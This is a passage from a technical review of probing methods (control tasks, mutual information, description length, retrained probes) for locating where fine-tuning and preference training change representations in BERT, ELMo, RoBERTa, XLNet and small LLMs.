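Hewitt and Liang also built a control for dependency edge prediction, in which the probe picks out each word's parent in the parse tree. For the control, they randomly assigned each word form one of three rules, which attach the word to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. A bilinear probe, which scores a pair of words by multiplying their vectors through a learned matrix, reached 89.0% on real edges and 82.4% on the random rules, for a selectivity of 6.6. (The paper's text gives 16.7, but that figure is for the version with dropout.) An MLP with one hidden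 layer reached 92.3% and 93.0%, so it learned the random rules slightly better than the syntax. With two hidden layers, the MLP reached 93.9% and 92.0%. The extra accuracy of the MLPs may reflect syntactic information that a bilinear probe cannot extract, or just greater capacity. These results are a reason to be more cautious about Tenney and colleagues' edge probes, which contain an MLP, than about Liu and colleagues' linear ones.

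### Which ELMo layer has part of speech

Several studies had found that part-of-speech probes do better on ELMo's layer 1 than on its layer 2. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison with a linear probe and added an untrained network that mixes ELMo's word vectors at random.

| Hidden states | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
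| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Layer 1 leads by 0.6 points on accuracy, but layer 2 leads by 5.4 points on selectivity, so the choice of score determines which layer appears to encode part of speech better.

Hewitt and Liang's explanation is that word identity is a strong clue to part of speech and is easier to read from layer 1, which is closer to the word vectors. The results for the untrained network fit this explanation. The network has learned nothing about grammar from context, yet a probe on it comes within 0.3 points of the layer 2 probe's part-of-speech accuracy and has the highest control accuracy of the three. A probe on layer 2 gets less help from word identity, so it must rely more on other information in the hidden states to reach 96.6%.

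I would be wrong, though, to conclude that layer 2 represents part of speech better.

The 5.4-point gap in selectivity is a 6.0-point drop in control accuracy minus a 0.6-point drop in accuracy on the real task. Nearly all of the gap reflects how easily the probe can identify the words. The comparison shows that word identity confounded the earlier ranking by accuracy.

The reversal also depends on the task and the probe. For dependency edges, the MLP is again more selective on layer 2 than on layer 1 (1.4 against −1.0). With the bilinear probe, however, layer 1 has higher accuracy (89.7 against 84.5) and selectivity (6.7 against 6.2). Hewitt and Liang nevertheless describe the advantage of layer 2 as consistent across all probes.

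### How adaptation can change accuracy through word identity

The same confound can arise when someone compares a base model with an adapted one. Suppose they fine-tune a model to judge sentiment and then probe layer 11 for part of speech.

| | Base model | Adapted model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, real task | 95 | 93 | −2 |
| Accuracy, control task | 75 | 60 | −15 |
| Selectivity | 20 | 33 | +13 |
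| Accuracy with the word vector supplied | 97 | 97 | 0 |

The drop in accuracy suggests that fine-tuning removed some information about part of speech, but the rise in selectivity suggests that it added some. A simpler account is that fine-tuning made individual words harder to tell apart. A sentiment classifier has little need to distinguish "awful" from "dreadful", so layer 11 may come to represent them almost identically. The probe would then be less able to use word identity to predict part of speech, even if the layer's information about grammatical context is unchanged. Adaptation to a task that rewards copying exact words could instead raise part-of-speech accuracy.

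The last row of the table distinguishes these accounts. It uses conditional probing, which Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed as a direct remedy. They train one probe on the hidden state $h$ joined to a baseline vector $B$, here the word's layer-0 vector, and another on $B$ joined to zeros. The score is the difference in performance:

$$\mathrm{Perf}([B; h]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B; \mathbf{0}]).$$

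Because both probes receive the word, a layer's score does not fall when the word becomes harder to decode from that layer. The score measures only the information the layer adds. A study that compares a model before and after adaptation should take $B$ from the base model throughout, since full fine-tuning can also change the word vectors.

For ELMo, the ordinary comparison with the word layer gives layer 1 a gain of 0.20 bits about part of speech and layer 2 a gain of 0.16. Conditional probing gives gains of 0.22 and 0.20, which halves layer 1's lead. In RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, Hewitt and colleagues found that the part-of-speech information available from the word vectors fades in the upper layers, while the information that comes from context persists much deeper. An ordinary layer profile combines the two and shows a decline. Conditional probing reduced the differences between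 layers for dependency labels but made no difference for named entities or sentiment, so the severity of the confound depends on the property being probed.

Both remedies suit properties of single words. Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to apply control tasks to properties of whole sentences. Words recur, so a probe can memorise a random label for each one and apply it to new text, but most sentences occur only once, so a probe could rarely reuse a label it had memorised for a sentence.

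### Why mutual information cannot locate a change

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, raised a more basic problem. If probing is supposed to measure how much information hidden states contain about a property, they argue, its natural target is mutual information:

$$I(Z;R) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid R).$$

Here $Z$ is the property, $R$ is the hidden states, and $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty in bits. In their English data, a word's part of speech has 3.61 bits of uncertainty. A probe that uses the hidden state from a multilingual BERT reduces this to 0.23 bits.

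Alain and Bengio's point about the data processing inequality implies that hidden states cannot hold more information about $Z$ than the sentence $S$ they come from. Pimentel and colleagues argue in three steps that hidden states also hold at least as much information about $Z$ as $S$ does.

1. The network computes $R$ from $S$, so $I(Z;R) \le I(Z;S)$.
2. If no two sentences produce the same hidden states, some function maps the hidden states back to the sentence. Applying the inequality to that function gives $I(Z;S) \le I(Z;R)$.
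3. The two quantities are therefore equal.

The assumption in step 2 is mild. There are only countably many possible sentences, and the vector space is continuous, so two sentences are extremely unlikely to have exactly the same vector (ignoring the limited precision of computers).

This argument does not depend on training, so it applies to the base model, the adapted model and a network with random weights, at every layer whose hidden states are unique in this way. Fine-tuning therefore does not change the mutual information at any such layer. A perfect estimate of $\Delta_l$ would be zero at all of them, so mutual information cannot show where a change occurred.

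A formula from Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, helps to explain what layer profiles show instead. A probe's cross-entropy loss is the average number of bits by which the correct labels surprise it. It breaks down as

$$\text{loss} = H(Z) - I(Z;R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q),$$

where $p$ is the true distribution of labels given the hidden states, $q$ is the probe's prediction, and the KL term measures how far $q$ falls short of $p$. On the same test data $H(Z)$ is constant. If $I(Z;R)$ is constant too, any difference in expected loss between two layers, or between two models at one layer, comes from the KL term. It reflects how closely this type of probe, with this much training data, can approach the ideal prediction.

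Pimentel and colleagues instead recommend the most accurate probe available, however complex, because the loss gives a lower bound on mutual information. They also object that selectivity penalises memorising, which is part of knowing a language, since speakers have to learn which words are nouns. Their position is reasonable for measuring how much the hidden states could reveal. It is less helpful for finding where training changed them, because a powerful enough probe with enough data would show no difference between layers.

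In practice no probe comes close to extracting all the information in a representation. Pimentel and colleagues tried 50 probe settings for each estimate and compared multilingual BERT with static word vectors in eleven languages. In six of them, BERT appeared to hold less information about part of speech than the static vectors, by 0.13 bits in Turkish. In theory BERT cannot hold less, but the probes had more trouble learning from its vectors with the data available. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledged this and called for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction.

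### Usable information

One definition had appeared a few months earlier. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure information relative to the predictors that an observer is able to use. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be a family of predictors, such as all linear probes. The uncertainty that remains after seeing $R$ is the lowest expected loss that any member of the family can reach:

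$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid R) = \inf_{q \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 q(Z \mid R)\right].$$

Usable information, or $\mathcal{V}$-information, is the reduction in uncertainty compared with having no input:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Z) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid R).$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, usable information is the same as ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, computation can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the decrypted text. A reader who can't break the code still learns nothing from it.

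The same thing can happen between two layers. Suppose a layer holds two independent numbers, $a$ and $b$, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the property is whether they differ. Together they determine the answer, so the mutual information is 1 bit, but a linear probe cannot use that information. The answer is yes half the time whatever the value of $a$, and the same is true of $b$, so the probe's loss is lowest when it gives every input a probability of one half. The usable information is therefore 0 bits. If the next layer also computes $|a-b|$, a linear probe can read the answer from that number, and the usable information rises to 1 bit while the mutual information stays at 1 bit.

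Suppose fine-tuning made an existing layer compute $|a-b|$. This would be a real change located in that layer, but it would add no information about the input. *Data Checklist* (2024) says that features in general can make existing information more usable without creating any. A property becomes more decodable in exactly this sense. A linear probe's loss on test data estimates how much information is usable by linear probes, and an MLP's loss estimates how much is usable by a larger family of probes.

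The definition does not determine which family of probes to use. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice as a hypothesis about how the network encodes the property. A before-and-after comparison must at least use the same family for both models. Results from linear probes apply only to how linearly readable the property is.

### Description length

Usable information depends on the best probe in a family, not on how much data it takes to find that probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) includes this effort in the score. In its setup, a sender and a receiver both have the hidden states, but only the sender has the labels, which it must transmit in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, so the label takes fewer bits when the probe is more confident in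 it.

The receiver doesn't have a trained probe at the start. In the online code, the two sides build one together. They divide the $n$ examples into blocks that end at positions $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$. The sender transmits the first block without any probe, at $\log_2 K$ bits per label for $K$ possible labels. Both sides then train identical probes on that block, and the sender uses the probe's predictions to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until the end. The total length is

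$$L = t_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{i=2}^{S} \; \sum_{j=t_{i-1}+1}^{t_i} \left[-\log_2 q_{i-1}(z_j \mid h_j)\right],$$

where $h_j$ is the hidden state of example $j$, $z_j$ is its label, and $q_{i-1}$ is the probe trained on the first $t_{i-1}$ examples.

An invented dataset has 800 examples, four possible labels, and blocks ending at examples 100, 200, 400 and 800. After training on all 800 examples, the probes on both layers reach 95% accuracy on a separate test set.

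| Examples sent | Probe trained on | Layer A, bits per label | Layer A, total | Layer B, bits per label | Layer B, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | nothing | 2.0 | 200 | 2.0 | 200 |
| 101–200 | 100 examples | 0.6 | 60 | 1.6 | 160 |
| 201–400 | 200 examples | 0.4 | 80 | 1.0 | 200 |
| 401–800 | 400 examples | 0.3 | 120 | 0.4 | 160 |
| Whole set | | | 460 | | 720 |

Without a probe, the labels would take 1,600 bits. Layer A's code is much shorter than layer B's because its probe predicts well after only 100 examples. Suppose layer B were the base model's layer 11 and layer A were the same layer after fine-tuning. The difference in accuracy would be zero, but the property would have become considerably easier to learn. The comparison requires the same examples, order and blocks for both layers, since each of these affects the total code length.

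Voita and Titov applied the online code to Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. Their accuracies differ slightly from those above because the probe and test set are different.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, control | Code, real (kilobits) | Code, control (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
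| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0 the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags take a much longer code, which means the probe needs far more effort to learn them. Layers 1 and 2 are almost equal in accuracy, and their order depends on the random seed. Layer 1 scored 97.48 and layer 2 scored 97.31 with one seed, but 97.38 and 97.48 with another. The code lengths were stable over five seeds and were shorter for layer 1.

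Selectivity favoured layer 2, so the two remedies for raw accuracy disagree. They disagree because selectivity subtracts the control task, not because one remedy uses percentages and the other bits. Subtracting the real code from the control code also puts layer 2 ahead, with 602 kilobits to layer 1's 419. The code for the real task alone gives a layer credit for anything that helps the probe, including word identity that is easy to read, whereas subtracting the control counts that against the layer. A researcher has to decide whether word identity should count before using either score to answer a question about location.

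Voita and Titov also tested a variational code, which includes the bits needed to send the probe's weights. Its training method removes unneeded units. At layer 1, the probe trained on the real tags kept 55 and 35 units in its two hidden layers, and the probe trained on the random tags kept 272 and 260. The variational and online codes usually give similar results, but they sometimes differ on which layer is best. On named entities, the online code is slightly shorter at layer 2 than at layer 1 (26 kilobits against 27), while the variational code is shorter at layer 1 (27 against 30). The two codes differ in the same way on relation classification. Small differences in code length are no more reliable as evidence of location than small differences in accuracy.

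These scores also need more data than plain accuracy for the same statistical guarantee. *On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) starts from a bound on the gap between a trained probe's accuracy and the best its family can reach. The bound doubles for the difference in accuracy between a real task and a control task. It shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so returning it to its original size takes four times as many. For the online code, the bound grows in proportion to $n/t_1$, which is 1,000 when the first block is 0.1% of the data.

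Their absolute recommendations are less reliable. They suggest about 40,000 training examples for a margin of five points with vectors of 4,096 numbers. That figure assumes $2^{32} \times 4{,}097$ possible probes, but 4,097 weights with $2^{32}$ values each allow $(2^{32})^{4{,}097}$ combinations. With the corrected count, the bound exceeds 100 percentage points even at 65,536 examples, so it provides no guarantee.

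### Control accuracy also depends on the model

Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks as tasks that only the probe itself can learn. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) tested that assumption by training each probe on the pretrained GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. If control accuracy measured the probe alone, it should be about the same on any hidden states. One of the paper's methods uses no separate classifier, but leaves GPT-2 frozen and learns a series of vectors, placed before the input, that lead the model to output the right label.

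| Method | Control task, pretrained | Control task, random weights | Selectivity, pretrained | Real task, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned prompt | 74.48 | 7.66 | 19.80 | 13.14 |
| MLP | 69.58 | 45.71 | 24.43 | 47.89 |
| Linear probe | 48.75 | 35.76 | 40.81 | 38.84 |

Control accuracy fell for every method when the weights were random, and it fell almost to zero for the learned prompt. The two usual checks also reverse which methods rank best and worst. The learned prompt has the worst selectivity of the three but does best on the random-network check, where a good probe should fail. Its accuracy there was 13.14%, barely above the 12.58% from always guessing the most common tag.

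This also undermines an argument by Zhu and Rudzicz, who concluded that control tasks are nearly equivalent to a control that randomises the hidden states instead of the labels. Their derivation assumes that the control labels are independent of the hidden states, but each label depends on the word, which the hidden states help to identify. Their experiments give the conclusion only modest support. Over more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two criteria was 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. They regard this as high agreement because the accuracy and loss versions of a single criterion correlate no better.

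The base and adapted models each have their own control accuracy, so subtracting it does not remove a fixed contribution from the probe. Selectivity, which is task accuracy minus control accuracy, can change because either accuracy changed. Adaptation studies should therefore report both accuracies alongside selectivity.

The type of probe can also affect where a property appears to be. With the MLP, Li and colleagues found part of speech lowest in GPT-2 and coreference highest, consistent with the pipeline order reported for BERT. With the learned prompt, they found semantic roles lowest and part of speech highest. The probe may not be the only cause of this reversal, because the two methods also measure location differently. The MLP measure is based on the probe's weights over layers, and the prompt measure is based on which attention heads (the separate units of an attention step) survive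 pruning.

### Surface differences between sets of texts

Many recent probes separate two sets of texts, such as true and false statements or preferred and rejected answers, rather than label words. Random labels are not a sufficient control for these probes, because the sets may differ in length, topic or style, and a probe will use any difference that helps separate them. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) proposes using the strongest classifier that can be built from these surface differences as an additional control.

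Braun studies benchmark contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data. A contamination probe classifies texts by whether the model has seen them. In WikiMIA, a common test set for such probes, the seen and unseen texts come from different periods, and a classifier with no access to the model separates them with 85.5% accuracy. A probe's 85% accuracy on WikiMIA is therefore no evidence of what the model remembers.

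Braun found that subtracting the surface classifier's accuracy from the probe's is an unreliable correction. In simulations with no contamination, a test based on the largest difference across layers gave a false alarm in 3% of runs when the surface classifier had 96 features and in 98.8% when it had 1,200. With a fixed number of examples, a classifier with more features had more parameters to estimate and scored lower, which made the probe's advantage look larger.

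Comparing layers avoids that problem, because the surface classifier's score is the same for every layer and cancels. But layers also differ in how easily a probe can read surface features from them. Braun measured this on two models from Pythia, a family of open language models, by splitting texts from outside the training data according to a surface feature. On WikiMIA, the probe's accuracy on this split varied by 12.6 points across the layers of one model and by 29.1 points in the other. Braun subtracts this baseline from each layer's score, but the estimate is noisy. In a later test on deliberately contaminated models, one apparent detection went from $p = 0.0075$ to $p = 0.0745$ once the calculation included the baseline's uncertainty.

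A before-and-after study on the same texts has the same advantage and weakness. The surface classifier's score cancels from $\Delta_l$, but a change in how easily a probe can read the surface features does not. Suppose rejected answers tend to be shorter than preferred ones. If post-training makes length easier to read at layer 20, a probe for preferred answers will improve there even if nothing else about the layer has changed. Training a second set of probes to predict length, on both models and at every layer, would show whether this happened, and matching preferred and rejected answers for length would prevent the probe from using length to tell them apart.

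## Training the same probe before and after adaptation

The controls described so far help interpret a probe's score on one model. To attribute a difference between two scores to adaptation, a researcher must also keep everything else in the comparison the same. The standard method is to train a new probe of the same kind on each model and compare the results layer by layer.

### The procedure

1. Choose the property, the labelled texts, and the split into training and test data, and use them for both models.
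2. Choose the kind of probe, the tokens it takes its input from, and the tuning budget, which is the number of probe settings to try on each model.
3. Train one probe on every layer of the base model and another on every layer of the adapted model.
4. Repeat with different random seeds, both for the probes and for the adaptation itself.
5. Average the accuracies at each layer and subtract the base model's average from the adapted model's.

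With 13 layers (counting layer 0), three fine-tuning runs and five probe seeds, probing one property requires training 65 probes on the base model and 195 on the adapted models.

The probes for the two models should get the same tuning budget but not necessarily the same settings. Suppose fine-tuning doubles the size of the hidden states at layer 11. A linear probe can then make the same predictions with weights half as large, which makes a penalty on squared weights a quarter as large. The same penalty strength would therefore restrain the probe less on the adapted model than on the base model.

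A fresh probe can also adjust to a new arrangement of the hidden states. If fine-tuning multiplies every hidden state at a layer by an invertible matrix $M$, a probe with weights $W$ on the base model has an exact counterpart on the adapted model, because

$$(WM^{-1})(Mh) = Wh.$$

A retrained probe can do as well as it did before adaptation even if every number in the hidden state has changed. Its score measures whether the property is still decodable, so a stable score doesn't establish that the model still represents the property in the same way.

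### Edge probes on three fine-tuned versions of BERT

Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, applied this method to BERT-base, which they fine-tuned separately on three tasks. In MNLI, the model classifies whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. In SQuAD, it marks where the answer to a question starts and ends in a Wikipedia passage. In dependency parsing, it finds each word's parent in the parse tree and labels the relation between them. The researchers included parsing as a contrast because earlier work suggested that the base model already held much of the information needed for it.

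All three models learned their tasks. The first reached 83.3% accuracy on MNLI, the second reached an F1 of 89.2 on SQuAD, and the third, a parser, found the right parent and relation for 96.3% of words. Merchant and colleagues then froze each model and trained new edge probes on it. The table gives the base model's F1 on six of the eight probing tasks, followed by differences from that score.

| Probing task | Base F1 | After MNLI | After SQuAD | After parsing | Word vectors only | Random weights |
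|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.53 | −0.17 | −1.52 | −0.22 | −8.99 | −13.61 |
| Constituents | 84.35 | −2.18 | +0.08 | +4.35 | −24.13 | −12.88 |
| Dependencies | 95.45 | −0.51 | −2.49 | +0.18 | −15.57 | −18.19 |
| Semantic roles | 92.87 | −0.36 | −2.90 | −0.50 | −13.57 | −15.04 |
| Coreference | 95.72 | −0.49 | −0.84 | −1.22 | −5.82 | −6.15 |
| Relations | 79.50 | −0.75 | −0.37 | −2.53 | −20.68 | −40.53 |

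The largest loss from fine-tuning, 2.90 points on semantic roles after SQuAD, is half the smallest loss for either baseline. The baselines also show the scale of these losses better than the F1 scores do. Context adds 13.57 points on semantic roles over word vectors alone, and the probe lost about a fifth of that gain after SQuAD training. The loss of 1.52 points on part of speech is about a sixth of what context adds there, though it is small relative to the F1 score of 97.53.

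In the parsing column, training on dependencies raised the constituent score by 4.35 points but the dependency score by only 0.18. One reason is that the dependency score had less room to rise. The other is that the edge-probing version of the task supplies each word's parent, and finding the parent is a large part of what the parser learned.

### Which layers the edge probes read

The table has one score per task and model, with no layer number. Merchant and colleagues followed the procedure of Tenney and colleagues, who gave their probe either BERT's top layer joined to the word vectors or a learned mix of all layers. Merchant and colleagues do not say which version they used, and it is not clear from their base scores. Their score on constituents (84.35) is closer to Tenney and colleagues' top-layer result (83.7) than to the mix (86.7), but their score on dependencies (95.45) is closer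 to the mix (95.1) than to the top layer (93.0). Their coreference score is more than five points above both.

Neither version could locate a change. If the probe had only the top layer and the word vectors, a drop in its score could originate in any layer, because the top layer depends on all the others. If it had a mix of all the layers, a loss in some of them might not lower its score. Suppose SQuAD training removed all information about semantic roles from layers 10 to 12 and left layers 1 to 9 as they were. The probe would give its weight to the lower layers, and its score might fall very little. The table is therefore evidence of how much the network as a whole retains, but not of where fine-tuning changed it.

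### The structural probe and the gains from layer 5

Merchant and colleagues got their layer-by-layer evidence from a structural probe, a design that Hewitt and Manning had introduced in 2019. It tests whether distances between hidden states match distances in the parse tree, where the distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. The probe learns a single matrix $B$, here of size $512 \times 768$, and predicts the tree distance between words $i$ and $j$ as a squared norm:

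$$\lVert B(h_i - h_j)\rVert^2 = \big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)^\top \big(B(h_i - h_j)\big).$$

The square allows the distances along a path to add up. In "the dog chased cats", the verb is the root, "dog" and "cats" are linked to it, and "the" is linked to "dog". An ideal $B$ could place the words as follows:

| Word | Position after applying $B$ | Squared length | Depth in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| chased | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
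| dog | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| cats | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| the | (1, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 |

The path from "the" to "cats" has three links. The difference between their positions is $(1, -1, 1)$, whose squared length is 3, while its ordinary length is $\sqrt{3}$. A second version of the probe predicts a word's depth (its distance from the root) as $\lVert Bh_i \rVert^2$.

Merchant and colleagues scored each version by the rank correlation between predicted and true values, and by a stricter measure. For depth, the stricter measure was how often the word with the smallest predicted depth was the root. For distance, they connected the words into the tree with the smallest total predicted distance and calculated the share of links that matched the true parse.

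In the parsing model, all of these scores improved from as early as layer 5. Later layers cannot affect layer 5, so some of the responsible weight changes must be in layers 1 to 5. The gains in later layers are harder to locate, because an improvement at layer 9 could be carried forward from layer 5. The layer where a difference first appears is therefore a better guide to the location of a change than the layer where the difference is largest. In a separate similarity comparison in the same paper, the parsing model also diverges from the base model at around layers 4 and 5.

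Probe performance dropped slightly on the MNLI and SQuAD models, mostly at the final layer, and it dropped more on the strict scores than on the correlations. A small error can change a strict score completely. If the probe swaps the two shallowest words in a 20-word sentence and ranks everything else correctly, it gets the root wrong, but the rank correlation falls only from 1 to 0.998 (ignoring ties). Merchant and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning on these tasks removed some syntactic information but barely changed the relevant part of the hidden states.

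### Separating changes from noise

Merchant and colleagues report variations of ±0.5 points between probing runs, ±0.7 between fine-tuning runs from one checkpoint, and ±1.0 between pretraining runs. They do not define the ± figures. If the first two are independent standard deviations, they combine to

$$\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.7^2} \approx 0.86.$$

With a standard deviation of about 0.85, the change of −0.51 on dependencies after MNLI is 0.6 standard deviations from zero, well within the noise, and the change of −2.90 on semantic roles after SQuAD is 3.4 standard deviations away. The base score also comes from a probing run, and including that run's variation raises the combined standard deviation to about 1.0. The pretraining variation should largely cancel if both models in a comparison start from the same checkpoint.

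With either figure, five of the paper's 24 differences exceed two standard deviations:

- constituents after parsing, +4.35
- semantic roles after SQuAD, −2.90
- relations after parsing, −2.53
- dependencies after SQuAD, −2.49
- constituents after MNLI, −2.18.

About one of the 24 comparisons would pass that threshold by chance, and the last one listed is the weakest. Merchant and colleagues describe all the effects as comparable to the variation between fine-tuning runs. This is true for most of the table, but the first effect listed is six times the variation they cite.

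There may also be a small general loss that no single cell can establish, since 21 of the 24 differences are negative. Those 21 aren't independent evidence, though, because all three differences in a row share one base score, and a base score that was too high by chance would push the whole row down. The noise figures are also rough, because they cover all eight tasks at once. In Tenney and colleagues' study, the 95% interval was about ±1 for the first proto-role dataset and ±0.5 or less for most other tasks.

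These figures also help in planning a new study. With one fine-tuning run and one probe per model, the standard deviation of a difference is about 1.0. Using five probe seeds takes little extra compute but reduces it only to 0.77, because the variation between fine-tuning runs remains. Three fine-tuning runs with five probe seeds each reduce it to 0.48.

### What "no catastrophic forgetting" means here

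Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. Merchant and colleagues found none in BERT and called fine-tuning "a conservative process". Their probes justify a fairly specific version of this claim, which is that a new edge probe trained on its own data can still recover most of the tested linguistic labels after fine-tuning. This can be true despite losses such as those on semantic roles and dependencies after fine-tuning on SQuAD, and even despite a severe loss in particular layers, if the probe could use others.

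A probe's success does not imply that the fine-tuned model uses the information the probe recovers. Merchant and colleagues mention earlier studies in which fine-tuned models relied on shortcuts, such as how many words two sentences share, and suggest that syntax may be available in the hidden states without affecting the predictions.

The choice of probing texts may also make the change look smaller than it is. The probes ran on sentences from standard linguistic datasets rather than on MNLI sentence pairs or SQuAD questions and passages, and the paper's similarity comparison found smaller changes on text unlike the fine-tuning data. To learn how fine-tuning changes the model's encoding of syntax when it answers questions, a researcher would have to label the syntax of SQuAD passages and probe those.

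### BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet layer by layer

In *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?*, Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021) trained a separate linear probe on every layer of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, three models of the same size. RoBERTa uses a revised version of BERT's pretraining recipe, and XLNet learns to predict tokens in varying orders. They fine-tuned each model on six tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, with three runs each. The probes predicted part of speech, the boundaries and types of short phrases, and semantic tags for individual words.

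BERT kept its full linguistic accuracy up to layer 9 for most tasks, then declined by varying amounts depending on the task. After fine-tuning on MNLI, the decline began earlier, between layers 5 and 7. In RoBERTa and XLNet it began at layer 5 and was much steeper, with accuracy falling by more than 35% in RoBERTa and 70% in XLNet. The lower layers of these two models stayed within 2% of their base versions. Reporting only XLNet's best layer would therefore miss almost all of the forgetting that appears at its top layer.

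For BERT, the results agree with Merchant and colleagues' finding that most linguistic information survives fine-tuning, and they add the layer numbers missing from the edge-probe table. The results for the other two models show that it is not safe to generalise this finding beyond BERT.

Durrani and colleagues also found that the upper layers kept more linguistic information after fine-tuning on three of the GLUE tasks (STS-B, RTE and MRPC) than on the other three (SST-2, QNLI and MNLI). They took this as a sign that the first group depends more on linguistic knowledge. Dataset size could also explain the difference, because the tasks in the first group have a few thousand training examples each, while those in the second have between about 67,000 and 393,000. They used the same fine-tuning settings for every task, so the models trained on the larger datasets probably received many more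 weight updates. Stopping every model after the same number of updates would help separate the two explanations.

They next ranked individual neurons (single entries of the hidden states at any of the 13 layers) by how much a part-of-speech probe relied on them, then trained probes on only the top 5% or the bottom 5%.

| Model | Top 5%, base | Top 5%, after SST-2 | Bottom 5%, base | Bottom 5%, after SST-2 |
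|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 96.0 | 95.9 | 94.9 | 94.2 |
| RoBERTa | 96.7 | 95.6 | 95.3 | 60.4 |
| XLNet | 96.5 | 95.0 | 91.2 | 35.2 |

In the base models, even the least useful neurons predict part of speech well, so the information is highly redundant. Fine-tuning removed much of that redundancy from RoBERTa and XLNet but not from BERT. In RoBERTa and XLNet, the most useful neurons also shifted towards the lower layers. These results are not fully independent of the layer profiles, because if the upper layers stop encoding part of speech, their neurons will rank among the least useful.

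After XLNet was fine-tuned on QNLI, a probe on its bottom neurons predicted part of speech with only 10.3% accuracy. Always guessing "singular noun" would have done better, because singular nouns make up roughly 13% of the Penn Treebank. The probe may have trained badly on those neurons, perhaps because its settings did not suit the fine-tuned model. Durrani and colleagues list one pair of penalty strengths per property and architecture, which suggests that they used the same pair for the base and fine-tuned versions.

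They also checked selectivity, but they report it once per architecture, not for each fine-tuned model. Part of the decline in the upper layers may therefore reflect words becoming harder to identify, as in the invented sentiment example earlier.

In a last experiment, Durrani and colleagues removed either the top or the bottom six layers of each model. On MNLI, RoBERTa scored 86.4% when complete, 84.4% without its top six layers and 61.6% without its bottom six. The figures for BERT were 84.0%, 81.2% and 78.4%. Durrani and colleagues link RoBERTa's large drop to the linguistic information in its lower layers. But removing those layers also feeds raw word vectors into layer 7, which was trained on the output of layer 6, and this mismatch alone could cause much of the drop.

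### Preference probes across six alignment algorithms

Researchers now apply retrained probes to post-training as well. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, from June 2026, compares six ways of training a model towards preferred answers. PPO and GRPO are reinforcement-learning methods, in which the model writes answers and receives rewards for them. DPO, SimPO, ORPO and KTO train directly on existing answers labelled as better or worse. The study used LoRA to apply all six to three models with 3 to 4 billion weights.

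For each pair of answers, the input to a linear probe is the hidden state at the end of the preferred answer minus the one at the end of the rejected answer. The probe has to distinguish this difference from its negative. The table gives the probe's accuracy at the best layer, with the layer number in brackets.

| Training method | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 84.4 (11) | 89.0 (24) | 76.6 (19) |
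| PPO | 84.7 (11) | 89.0 (22) | 76.6 (18) |
| SimPO | 84.6 (11) | 89.1 (24) | 76.6 (18) |
| DPO | 80.3 (13) | 84.7 (20) | 76.7 (18) |
| ORPO | 78.6 (25) | 85.4 (22) | 76.9 (18) |
| GRPO | 94.6 (13) | 94.8 (20) | 81.8 (19) |
| KTO | 95.8 (24) | 97.0 (25) | 92.2 (22) |

KTO and GRPO made preferences more decodable in all three models, PPO and SimPO had almost no effect, and DPO and ORPO made preferences less decodable in Llama and Qwen. With 10,000 pairs, test-set sampling gives each accuracy a standard error of about 0.4 points or less, so the 0.3-point gain for PPO on Llama is within sampling error, while the 4.1-point loss for DPO is too large to be explained by it. This standard error doesn't include variation between training runs, which in BERT was larger than the variation between probes.

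In one departure from the procedure, the comparison took each method's probing pairs from the version of the preference dataset that method used. Differences between versions don't explain every gap, since PPO and GRPO shared one version and ended 9.9 points apart on Llama, and DPO and SimPO shared another and ended 4.3 points apart. But KTO had its own version, made up of separately labelled answers instead of pairs, so its gains, the largest in the table, are the hardest to attribute to training.

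The proposed causes are less certain than the differences. The paper attributes KTO's result to a heavier penalty on bad answers than on good ones, but its list of settings gives both kinds of answer a weight of 1.0. ORPO's learning rate was ten times that of DPO, SimPO and KTO, so its effects may come partly from larger updates. The starting models had already been post-trained, so none of these results describes the step from a pretrained model to an assistant.

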